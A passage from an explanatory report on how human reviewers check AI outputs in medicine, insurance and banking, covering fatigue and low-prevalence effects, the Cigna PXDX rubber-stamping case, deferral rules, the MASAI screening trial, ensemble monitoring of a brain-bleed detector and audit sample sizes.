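|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | The reviewer catches fewer errors as a session goes on |
| Low-prevalence effect | She catches a small share from the start, and a smaller one as the AI improves |
| Mental fatigue | She checks worse late in the shift, even after changing tasks |
| Time pressure | She checks worse whenever the queue is long |

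People often confuse vigilance decrement with the low-prevalence effect. AHRQ uses "vigilance decrement" to describe clinicians becoming less watchful because an AI rarely makes errors. That is closer to the low-prevalence effect, and a break would not reverse it.

Signal detection theory shows how a reviewer can miss more errors without becoming any worse at recognising them. It separates her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, called d′ (d-prime), from the amount of evidence she wants before she objects. The formula is:

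d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs challenged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 could catch 84% of errors while challenging 16% of correct outputs. If she required stronger evidence before challenging an output, she could catch 50% of errors and challenge only 2.3% of correct outputs, and her d′ would still be 2.

Suppose an AI system's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and the reviewer moves from the first position to the second. In 1,000 outputs, the number of errors she misses falls from 16 to 10. The number of errors that reach patients therefore falls by less than half, even though the system makes only a fifth as many. Her move is understandable, because at the old threshold she would now challenge about 155 correct outputs to catch 17 errors.

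### Long sessions in breast screening

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used records from a trial that began in 2012 in 46 English screening centres. The records covered more than a million women and 360 experts, who read the mammograms without AI. The researchers counted how many cases each expert had read since their last break of at least 20 minutes.

| Position in the session | Women recalled for more tests | Mean time per case (seconds) |
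|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 |
| 100th case | 3.69% | 60.6 |
| 200th case | 3.24% | 55.1 |

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that the experts recalled fewer healthy women as they went on, with no significant change in the share of cancers detected. The researchers suggest that the experts became more reluctant to recall women and stopped searching sooner, as in Wolfe's model, without losing their ability to recognise cancer.

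The experts chose how long to work, and recall rates and reading times fell in sessions of every length. This makes it unlikely that the declines arose only because fast readers worked longer and dominated the later positions. In one arm of the trial, two experts read the same cases in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern, so easier cases at the end of the list can't explain the declines.

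The result for detected cancers rules out a severe decline in detection over 200 cases but leaves room for a moderate one. The odds ratio was 0.998 for every five extra cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 200 cases, or 40 steps of five, the interval runs from odds of detection about 21% lower to about 3% higher.

A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found that radiologists detected slightly fewer cancers over the first 100 cases, a drop of 0.2 per 1,000 women, or 5% in relative terms. They also recalled ten fewer healthy women per 1,000. That is one fewer cancer found for every 50 false alarms avoided, though the study had no data on cancers that screening missed.

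These results probably apply better to some kinds of AI review than to others. Mackworth's observers could miss a signal by looking away, whereas a mammogram, draft note or flagged payment stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. A display of live alarms is more like Mackworth's clock. The screening experts could also choose their own pace and breaks, which reviewers with a full queue may not be able to do. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, performance held up fairly well at low and medium workloads but declined over time when bags came quickly.

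Breaks only partly reversed the changes. Experts recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day, but 4.7% at the start of a session when the researchers also counted sessions that followed breaks as short as 20 minutes. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) had already found higher recall rates in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. Someone who looked only at recall rates could mistake this drop, which comes from experts settling in, for fatigue.

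Software that adjusts for fatigue needs a realistic model of how fatigue develops. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) presents a method that divides cases between an AI system and a person according to the person's recent workload. It assumes that people's performance improves during a warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve, and that cases handled by the AI don't tire them. The paper simulates this curve rather than measuring it in reviewers. The mammography readers showed something like a warm-up, but no clear decline within 200 cases.

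### Time pressure and reliance on AI

Time pressure seems to make people rely more on AI advice, though the evidence that it makes them accept wrong advice more often is weak. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this first without AI and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Each time, they had a time limit for half of the images.

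The researchers scored an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test. An earlier report on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), counts 38 correct judgements that experts changed after seeing wrong advice, about 7% of the 560 estimates made with AI. Experts also corrected 29 mistakes after seeing the advice. On average, estimates with AI were still closer to the true percentage, which is possible because an estimate can improve without crossing the 25% line.

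To measure reliance, the researchers divided the distance an expert moved from her first estimate by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining to the AI's estimate. A score of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a companion paper, reports that the average rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it.

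Greater reliance on the AI can make errors larger without increasing the number of overturned judgements. Suppose the true figure is 20%, the expert first says 20% and the AI says 40%. Her final estimate is 29.8% at a reliance of 0.49, without time pressure, and 31% at a reliance of 0.55, under time pressure. Both estimates are on the wrong side of the cutoff, so each counts as one error, but the second is further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues report that overturned judgements were no more frequent under time pressure, but the errors in them were larger.

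The finding about larger errors depends on just 38 judgements. Across all the images, time pressure had no statistically significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.19). Nobody estimated the images twice without AI, so some judgements may have crossed the threshold through ordinary variation. The system was accurate on only about half of the images, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people check an AI that is nearly always right.

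AHRQ's warning about time pressure therefore has some support, but other experiments have had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. In their own experiment, more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

People may not notice that they have started checking less. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants who oversaw AI tools described caring more about finishing the task under time pressure than about understanding how the AI had produced its output. Some participants' accounts suggested that they had not noticed the lapse at the time.

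### AI and the time it takes to read scans

AI can make each scan take longer to read, which matters if a hospital has already raised the number of scans it expects radiologists to read. Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2023) observed 50 prostate MRI readings before a German hospital introduced an AI detection system and 41 afterwards (*Prospective effects of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system for prostate imaging*). Mean time per case rose from 17.0 to 18.8 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51). For scans that looked highly suspicious, diagnostic reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes (p = 0.02). Radiologists reported no change in workload or stress.

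Gong and colleagues list the rise to 23.1 minutes without mentioning that it applied only to highly suspicious scans, so a reader of their review could easily conclude that AI had added seven minutes to every scan. They also report the p-value of 0.51 for workload, whereas the original abstract gives it for overall time.

The software may not have caused the whole increase even for suspicious scans. The study covered one department and had no comparison group. Quantib, the vendor, says in a reply published by Radiology Business that the readers were trainees, that different trainees took part before and after, and that the hardware did not match its specifications. Quantib has an interest in discounting the result, but a change of readers could affect reading times.

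Other studies have found large savings. Health Imaging's *AI assistance drops prostate MRI read times by 56%* describes research from Peking University First Hospital in which AI cut reading time from 423 to 185 seconds. Before AI, the German readings took more than twice as long as the Peking ones, so the two studies may have timed different parts of the work.

The apparent efficiency gains from imaging AI depend on how reviews combine studies. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* reports that efficiency improved in 22 of 31 studies, stayed the same in seven and got worse in two. In *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024) found that 67% of the 33 studies that timed tasks reported savings. But their three meta-analyses, which pooled results from 12 studies, showed no significant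 effect. Counting favourable studies gives a small, uncertain saving as much weight as a large, precise one.

The mix of scans may explain some of the disagreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of chest X-rays in which AI shortened reading when it found nothing abnormal but could lengthen it when there was an abnormality. If AI saved one minute on every clear scan and added seven on every suspicious one, it would save time overall only if fewer than one scan in eight was suspicious, which might be true at a screening clinic but not at a specialist cancer clinic.

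A flag can be particularly slow to check when it doesn't show where the problem is. In *Cognitive Load*, Ghodasara describes an on-call shift when software flagged a scan for a blocked blood vessel in the brain without showing its location. He spent five extra minutes looking for the blockage and never found it. He couldn't tell whether he or the software was wrong, and the doubt stayed with him after he moved on. By contrast, he finds that using software to draft report summaries leaves him less drained, even if it doesn't make him faster.

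### Burnout among radiologists who use AI

Burnout builds up over months, so measuring it can reveal strain that a study of one session would miss. Liu and colleagues surveyed 6,726 radiologists across China in 2023. After the researchers weighted the groups to make them more alike, 40.9% of those who used AI regularly or consistently were burnt out, compared with 38.6% of the others, with an odds ratio of 1.20 (confidence interval 1.10 to 1.30). In a related analysis, the odds ratio was 1.17 for regular use and 1.39 for consistent use, each compared with little or no use.

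The difference of 2.3 percentage points is small, and AI may not be the cause. Before weighting, the AI users worked a median of 45 hours a week and read 131 images a day, while the others worked 40 hours and read 100 images. Weighting narrowed these gaps but did not close them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that overworked radiologists may turn to AI for help.

The association was stronger among radiologists with low acceptance of AI, a measure that combined knowledge, confidence, attitude and intention to use it. Liu and colleagues also emphasise the combination of AI and a heavy workload, but they found no significant extra effect from it. Still, unlike the short studies of volunteers who used scribes, the survey gives no sign that AI had relieved burnout. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) identifies only one other recent study, also from China, that used validated questions to compare burnout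 with AI use in radiology.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software, PXDX, was more than a decade old and much simpler than current AI. It compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and flagged any mismatch. According to former employees, company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

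Reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, said that manual review would require hiring many more medical directors. Cigna monitored its reviewers closely, but the monthly scorecards it sent them measured how quickly they had cleared cases.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. It also rejected the description of doctors denying claims without examining them, but declined to give further details.

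The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna health plan members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued in federal court in California, alleging that Cigna broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica it was hard to imagine that a review lasting seconds could meet that standard. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with the state's law. Both standards concern the quality of a review, so a court would have to decide how much checking they require.

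A very short review time can prove that a reviewer did not read a record. At four words a second, a 300-word record takes 75 seconds to read, so a reviewer who spent 1.2 seconds on it did not read it. No single minimum time applies to every kind of review, though. Half of the mammogram readings in the English data took 36 seconds or less, and experts can sometimes sense that an image is abnormal within a quarter of a second, but they can't judge a file they haven't opened.

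An average can also hide large differences between cases. If doctors signed 99% of claims in batches at 0.2 seconds each and spent 100 seconds on each of the rest, the average would still be 1.2 seconds, but they would have given 3,000 of the 300,000 claims a real check. An investigator therefore needs the time spent on each case and a record of which documents the reviewer opened.

A short review doesn't prove that a denial was wrong, because Cigna's PXDX list may have been right about that claim. The list was wrong in the case of Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 blood test Cigna refused to cover. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial, so the number of successful appeals would greatly understate the number of mistakes.

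### Why an override rate can mislead

Managers who distrust review times may turn to the override rate. As with the sepsis alerts, it depends on the AI as well as on the reviewer:

Override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × w

Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and w is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Many combinations of the three produce the same override rate. The table shows four that produce a rate of 2% in 1,000 outputs.

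| AI errors | Errors caught | Errors passed | Correct outputs overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 0 |

The reviewer in the top row is perfect. The reviewer in the third row makes the results worse, because she lets every error through and adds 20 of her own. The reviewer in the bottom row makes only justified overrides, but lets four-fifths of the errors through.

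A change in the rate over a shift is also ambiguous. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether people accept more of an AI agent's work as they tire. A rise is worth investigating, but a manager who saw only the rate could wrongly conclude that reviewers were too tired to continue. The screening experts' recall rate had fallen 30% by their 200th case, yet they still found about as many cancers, as far as the study could tell.

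### Planted errors and independent second readings

Planted errors measure c directly, because the organisation knows which outputs are wrong. Airports routinely add images of fake weapons to baggage scans. In one study, screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes, with breaks when they wanted them, detected as many of these images as screeners who worked for 20 minutes.

A hospital that plants errors in AI-written notes would have to remove them before they reached a patient's record, even if the reviewer missed them. It would need to plant omissions as well as wrong facts, since omissions are harder to notice. If the AI errs in 2% of notes and the hospital adds a mistake to another 2%, reviewers see twice as many errors as usual. They may then catch a larger share than they would in ordinary work, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

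The detection rate for each hour of the shift would show whether reviewers get worse with time. The hospital should assign cases to hours at random. Otherwise, the effect of difficult cases arriving in the evening could look like fatigue. The hospital would need about 290 planted errors in the first hour and another 290 in the last to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 70%. Twenty reviewers who each saw one planted error in each of those hours would take about 15 shifts to reach that number. The test can therefore show whether a hospital's shifts are too long, but it can't quickly identify a tired individual.

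An auditor can instead look for real errors by independently rereading outputs that reviewers have already checked. Suppose reviewers override 20 of 1,000 outputs, and 15 of those overrides are right. The auditor rereads a random 200 of the 980 accepted outputs and finds eight errors. That suggests about 39 errors among all 980, so the reviewers caught 15 of about 54, or 28%. Because the sample is small, the number of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 75, and the share caught from 17% to 43%.

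The second reader should not see the AI's output or the first reader's decision until she has made her own decision, because two reviewers who see the same persuasive draft may miss the same mistake. English breast screening uses two readers, but in most of the centres that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied, the second could see the first reader's decision.

High agreement between two reviewers means little when both accept almost everything. If each overrides a random 2% of outputs, they will agree on about 96% by chance. Their disagreements are more useful, especially when later evidence can show who was right, as a biopsy can for a mammogram. Banks rarely find out whether a suspected money launderer was guilty, so they usually cannot tell which reviewer was wrong.

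## Sending fewer cases to human reviewers

A hospital, insurer or bank that can't give its reviewers more time can send them fewer cases. It can raise alert thresholds, switch off useless alerts, let the AI system decide the cases it will probably get right, or give low-risk cases a lighter review. Each of these lets some errors through, and estimating how many requires an audit of cases that nobody reviewed. The strongest evidence comes from breast screening, where a large Swedish trial cut the number of readings by 44% with no sign that radiologists missed more cancers.

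### Errors that each method lets through

| Method | What leaves the queue | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter alert threshold | Cases with middling scores | Real cases that score just below the new threshold |
| Removing useless alerts | A whole type of alert | The rare case in which that alert was right |
| Deferral (the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a person) | Cases the AI is probably right about | Mistakes the AI makes with confidence |
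| Risk tiers | Some or all of the review of low-risk cases | Problems that a fuller review would have found |
| Random audit instead of full review | Every case outside the sample | Errors outside the sample |

A stricter threshold can help patients even though the model misses more cases. In the earlier example, a sepsis model screened 1,000 patients, ten of whom had sepsis, and produced 107 alerts, eight of them true. Suppose a higher threshold lowers sensitivity from 80% to 60% and raises specificity from 90% to 97%. The reviewer now gets about 36 alerts, six of them true, and the model misses four patients instead of two. But she had time for only 72 of the original 107 alerts, and if she picked those at random, she would have seen five or six of the eight true ones on average. With the stricter threshold, she sees all six and has three hours left.

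Removing an alert is safest when the clinicians who see it can't usefully act on it, as with the hospital admission alert that also appeared to outpatient clinicians. Removing alerts just because doctors usually override them is riskier, since doctors may override alerts because they are fatigued as well as because the alerts are bad. Hospitals can apply the same test to AI-drafted messages that clinicians rarely use.

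Ren, Qu and Sun (2026), in *Human-centered digital ecosystem*, propose using AI as a "cognitive shield" that ranks, merges or filters low-value information before it reaches clinicians. They would first ask whether the hospital could eliminate or simplify the work, and use AI only for what remained. Their paper is an opinion piece, and they did not test the shield. They warn that a system that relieves one group of staff can create supervision or correction work for another, so a hospital should count the hours of everyone affected.

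### When a case is worth a reviewer's time

Deferral needs a rule for choosing cases. A simple one is to send a case to a person when:

(AI error probability − error probability after review) × cost of an error > cost of review + value of the scarce time used

The left side is the expected saving from review. The right side includes both the reviewer's pay and what she could have achieved by spending the time on another case.

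Suppose an error costs $2,000, a reviewed case still has a 1% chance of error, and each review costs $45 ($30 in direct costs and $15 for reviewers' scarce time).

| AI error probability | Expected saving from review | Saving minus the $45 cost | Send to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $60 | $15 | Yes |
| 3.25% | $45 | $0 | Break-even |
| 2% | $20 | −$25 | No |
| 0.5% | −$10 | −$55 | No |

In the bottom row, the AI makes fewer errors than the reviewer, so review would make the result worse even if it were free.

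When reviewers' time is scarce, its value rises as the queue grows. Suppose 1,000 cases arrive in a day. The AI has an 8% chance of error on 100 of them, 4% on 200 and 0.5% on the other 700. At $45 per review, 300 cases are worth reviewing, but the staff have time for only 150. They should review all 100 of the riskiest cases and 50 from the next group. Their time is now worth $30 a case on top of the $45, because at that combined price reviewing a case with a 4% chance of error only just breaks even.

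Reviewing those 150 cases prevents an average of 8.5 errors. Reviewing 150 at random would prevent only 1.4, because the AI would handle about 105 of them better than the reviewer.

The rule also depends on how well people review. If tired staff leave a 3% chance of error instead of 1%, reviewing a case with a 4% AI error rate saves only $20 and no longer looks worthwhile. A bank could use that result to justify automating the work when the better remedy might be to give staff more time for each case. Few organisations have measured the error rate after review, which they need to apply the rule properly.

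### How the rule can fail

The rule assumes that the AI's probabilities are calibrated. If the AI reports a 2% chance of error for a group of cases but gets 5% of them wrong, each review would save an average of $80 and cost $45. The rule leaves these cases unreviewed, so the organisation loses an average of $35 on each. A model can be accurate overall and still underestimate its errors in some groups of cases. Calibration can also drift after launch, when the patients or the fraudsters change.

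An average error cost can leave out rare disasters. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 cost $2,000 each and the other costs $10 million. The true average is about $12,000, which makes a case with a 2% chance of error well worth reviewing, with an expected saving of $120. But a bank could record several hundred errors without seeing the expensive one and continue to use $2,000 as the average. A hospital may also decide that no average is acceptable for some harms, such as a preventable death, and require review regardless of the rule's result.

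Errors can also fall unfairly. If the AI is wrong in 1.5% of cases for 90% of customers and in 6.5% for the other 10%, its overall error rate is 2%. A bank that applied the rule to the overall rate would automate everything, although review would save $110 per case for the smaller group. Estimating each group's error rate separately would fix this, if the bank has enough data on the smaller group. Measuring costs in money is unfair in another way, because a wrongly refused $200 claim costs the insurer little but might be a month's food for the claimant.

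### Assigning alerts within a fraud team

The simplest deferral systems send reviewers the cases where the model is unsure. Systems that use learning to defer also estimate whether a person would do better. Many of these systems ignore how much work people can handle. If one fraud analyst is better than all the others, such a system would send her everything. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022), she should ideally decide only the hardest cases, where her colleagues are most likely to be wrong.

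*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system called DeCCaF that takes capacity into account. One model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent, and another estimates each analyst's chance of judging it correctly. A solver then looks for the best way to divide the whole batch among the analysts without exceeding anyone's limit. Managers can change the limits each day without retraining the models, for example when people are on holiday or ill. The system needs only one analyst's past decision on each case, whereas many earlier methods needed every analyst to judge every case.

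The researchers tested it on a public dataset of a million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and a classifier shared the alerts. The table gives the average weighted total of mistakes per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a wrongly rejected honest applicant as 0.057.

| How alerts were decided | Alert model flags 5% of honest applicants | Alert model flags 15% |
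|---|---|---|
| Reject every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier decides everything | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random sharing among analysts and classifier | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Earlier deferral method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

Across these and four other scenarios with different costs, Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%, probably compared with the earlier deferral method, since the published costs imply a similar figure. In one scenario, where wrongly rejecting an honest applicant cost very little, the model of the analysts' abilities could not predict which decisions were likely to be right, and DeCCaF did no better than sharing cases at random.

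The classifier decided only about a tenth of the alerts because the researchers wanted to test how well the system matched alerts to people. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who should review which alert than about how many alerts a bank could decide without human review. The simulated analysts also never got tired, and every alert took up the same share of their capacity. Real analysts would need more time for the difficult ones. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, a fraud detection company.

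A bank that wanted to train such a system on its own records would also have incomplete data, because it usually discovers that a purchase was fraudulent only if it let the purchase through. When an analyst declines a payment, the bank may never learn whether she was right, so it can't use its records to score her fairly.

### Risk tiers in breast screening

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although most show no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could identify which mammograms needed only one reader. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

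*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations in the trial's interim analysis went to a single reader. That explains most of the 44% cut in workload. If 90 of every 100 women need one reading and 10 need two, radiologists do 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's final screening. The detection rates in the table's top row come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such trials.

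| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), although headlines reported it as a 12% cut. The researchers had set out to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%. They succeeded, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%, but they did not show that AI lowers the rate. Interval cancers were less often large or aggressive in the AI group, though Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only.

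The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The rates in the table imply that about two-thirds of the increase came from finding more cancers at screening and the rest from fewer interval cancers. Finding more cancers early usually helps, but some of the extra cancers might never have made the woman ill.

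MASAI tested triage and marking together, so it can't show how many cancers the missing second reader would have found. The marks may have made up for the loss of that reader. The 44% figure measures readings, not hours or mental effort. Recalls also add work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, gives interim recall rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without.

A trial in Spain went further and tested a strategy in which no radiologist would read low-risk mammograms. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), researchers led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot applied both this strategy and ordinary double reading to the mammograms of 31,301 women. Under the AI strategy, the AI declared low-risk images normal and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3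 cancers per 1,000 women.

It also raised the share of women recalled for more tests from 4.8% to 5.5%. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, describes the recall rate as non-inferior, but according to the trial's abstract, it was not. For every 1,000 women, the strategy found one more cancer and recalled about seven more women. The 63.6% does not include the work of examining those additional women.

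Every image in the Spanish trial also had an ordinary double reading, so no woman depended on the AI alone. A screening programme that adopted the strategy would lose that protection. Cancers in the unread images would be found only later, as interval cancers or at the next screening.

The effect on recalls varies between programmes. In Denmark, recalls fell by about 20% and reading workload by 33.5% after AI was introduced, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The benefits depend on the software and on where it fits into the screening process, so a hospital can't assume it will get Sweden's results with another product or threshold.

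A threshold can also reflect a workload target instead of a safety target. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review, describes a 2023 simulation in which researchers chose a threshold in advance so that the AI would clear about half of the examinations. That is a reasonable way to plan staffing, but someone still has to check how many cancers fall below the threshold.

### Five models that check another model

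Hospitals often can't inspect the inner workings of the AI tools they buy, so they can't tell which results are uncertain. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested a workaround for software that detects brain bleeds on CT scans. Their Ensemble Monitoring Model, developed at Stanford, runs each scan through five submodels with different designs, all trained to detect bleeds, and counts how many agree with the commercial tool.

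| Commercial tool's answer | More confidence than usual | Usual confidence | Less confidence than usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All five agree | Three or four agree | Two or fewer agree |
| No bleed | All five agree | One to four agree | None agree |

When confidence is low, a radiologist could set aside the tool's answer and read the scan as usual. In a test on 2,919 scans, agreement was a useful guide but far from a guarantee.

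| Submodels | Commercial tool right | Commercial tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five agreed with the tool | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

Fang and colleagues describe the 138 unanimous errors as a small share of all cases, about 4%, but they make up 23% of the tool's mistakes. In 117 of the 138, the tool and all five submodels missed a real bleed, usually because it was very faint. Adding models won't help much if they all tend to get the same scans wrong.

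These results are a reason for radiologists to keep reading the unanimous cases. At a clinic where 5% of scans show a bleed, about 506 scans in 1,000 would get a unanimous "no bleed", based on the published counts. Skipping those scans would halve the queue but miss four or five of the 50 bleeds. An error rate below 1% seems low enough to automate a decision when an error costs $2,000, but a missed brain bleed can kill. The researchers suggest using agreement to guide radiologists' attention, which is safer than using it to remove scans from the queue.

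Low-confidence warnings also cause false alarms. When the tool had found no bleed and only 5% of scans contained one, every 1,000 such scans produced roughly 14 false alarms and four corrected errors. Fang and colleagues think this is not worthwhile because the false alarm rate is higher than the gain in accuracy, but that comparison gives an unnecessary second review the same weight as a missed bleed. At $45 a review, checking all 18 flagged scans would cost $810 and prevent four errors, which would save money even if each error cost only $2,000. The objection is stronger if radiologists learn to ignore the warnings after repeated false alarms.

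The calculated gains assume that a radiologist who takes a second look is always right. The Stanford team writes in a policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), that the system can reduce radiologists' cognitive burden. The experiment did not measure that burden, and no radiologist used the system to read patients' scans. The brief also reports that performance differed by sex, age and race, so misleading confidence ratings could be more common for some groups of patients.

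### When only the hard cases are left

Removing easy cases makes the average case harder. Suppose a reviewer gets 100 cases a day, of which 80 take two minutes each and 20 take eight. The work takes 320 minutes, or 3.2 minutes per case. If the AI takes over the easy cases, the remaining 20 take 160 minutes, or eight minutes per case. A manager who still expects a case every 3.2 minutes will give her 100 hard cases a day, which would take more than 13 hours. In 320 minutes, she could review only 40. Even that workload might be more tiring than the old one, because she no longer has easy cases to give her a rest.

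Removing the easy cases from a queue may also help the reviewer catch more of the errors she sees. Errors make up a larger share of the remaining cases, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. She may also find it easier to stay interested.

Loss of practice, which Bainbridge warned about, is harder to offset. A radiologist who seldom sees a normal scan may forget how much normal scans vary. If the AI then fails or the hospital has to switch it off, she must read ordinary scans at full speed.

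Deferral can also distort performance reviews. Alves and colleagues point out that a system like theirs may send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose error rate then looks worse than her colleagues'. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases. Managers could compare analysts fairly on those cases, and the bank could use the results to update the system. The random cases would also give reviewers some practice on ordinary work. If an analyst received five a day and each took two minutes, they would add ten minutes of work.

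The law may also require a person to review every case, or certain decisions such as refusing a medical claim. MASAI's approach would meet such a rule, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The Spanish strategy might not, and its researchers called for studies of the legal and safety questions.

An insurer could let the AI approve claims but never refuse them. If the AI proposed to approve 900 claims in 1,000, doctors would review only the other 100. At five minutes per claim, that would take about eight hours instead of 83. Any wrong approvals would be payments the insurer didn't owe, which are usually much easier to correct than a patient's missed treatment.

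### How many cleared cases to audit

In a random audit, a person carefully checks a sample of the cases that no one reviewed. This is the main protection against confident mistakes, because the system sends cases to reviewers only when its confidence is low.

Suppose an auditor checks 300 cleared cases and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that all 300 cases are correct is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), which is about 1%. If the error rate were any higher, the chance of finding no errors would be below 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. For other sample sizes, three divided by the number of cases is a good approximation of the bound when the audit finds no errors.

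| Upper bound the organisation wants | Cases needed, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 3.25% (the break-even rate in the deferral example) | About 91 |
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |

The upper bound rises with each error found. In a sample of 300, it is about 1.6% with one error, 2.1% with two, and 2.6% with three. An organisation should set the sample size before it starts, because the bound no longer holds if it keeps checking until the result looks good.

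An audit of 300 cases can find no errors even when the AI is causing a lot of harm. If the AI clears 100,000 cases a year, an error rate of 1% means 1,000 errors. The audit would also probably miss a rare disaster. If one cleared case in 10,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. Checking for unfair errors needs a separate sample for each group, because a sample of 300 might include only 12 cases from a small minority, too few to reliably estimate that group's error rate.

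The auditor also has to recognise the errors. If she notices only 80% of them and finds none in 300 cases, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.25%. Planting known errors among the cases is one way to measure how many she notices. Payments that the AI has blocked are harder to audit, since the bank may never learn whether they were fraudulent.

An audit of 300 cases costs $13,500 at $45 a case and takes 25 hours at five minutes a case. That is modest for a bank that has automated 100,000 decisions, but it could be too much for a small clinic, which might need a year to accumulate 300 cleared cases. By then the vendor may have updated the model, and cases cleared by the old version are weak evidence about the new one. Small hospitals that run the same version could combine their samples, but a fault confined to one hospital might then go unnoticed.

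## Designing screens, workloads and shifts for reviewers

After an organisation has cut the queue, it still has to make the remaining cases manageable. It can change what reviewers see, how many cases they get and how long they work. Warnings about doubtful AI answers helped physicians in a 2026 trial. Members of the public were better at catching errors when they were asked for their own judgement before seeing the AI's, but this approach has had mixed results in medicine. Most other advice about screens comes from interviews and workshops, and the case for rotating staff rests largely on argument.

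### Five ways to change the screen

The table applies five methods to the £9,400 payment from the building firm.

| Method | What the investigator sees | What she does | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, detail on request | "First payment to this company", with a button for the account history | Opens the history only if she needs it | Mainly interviews |
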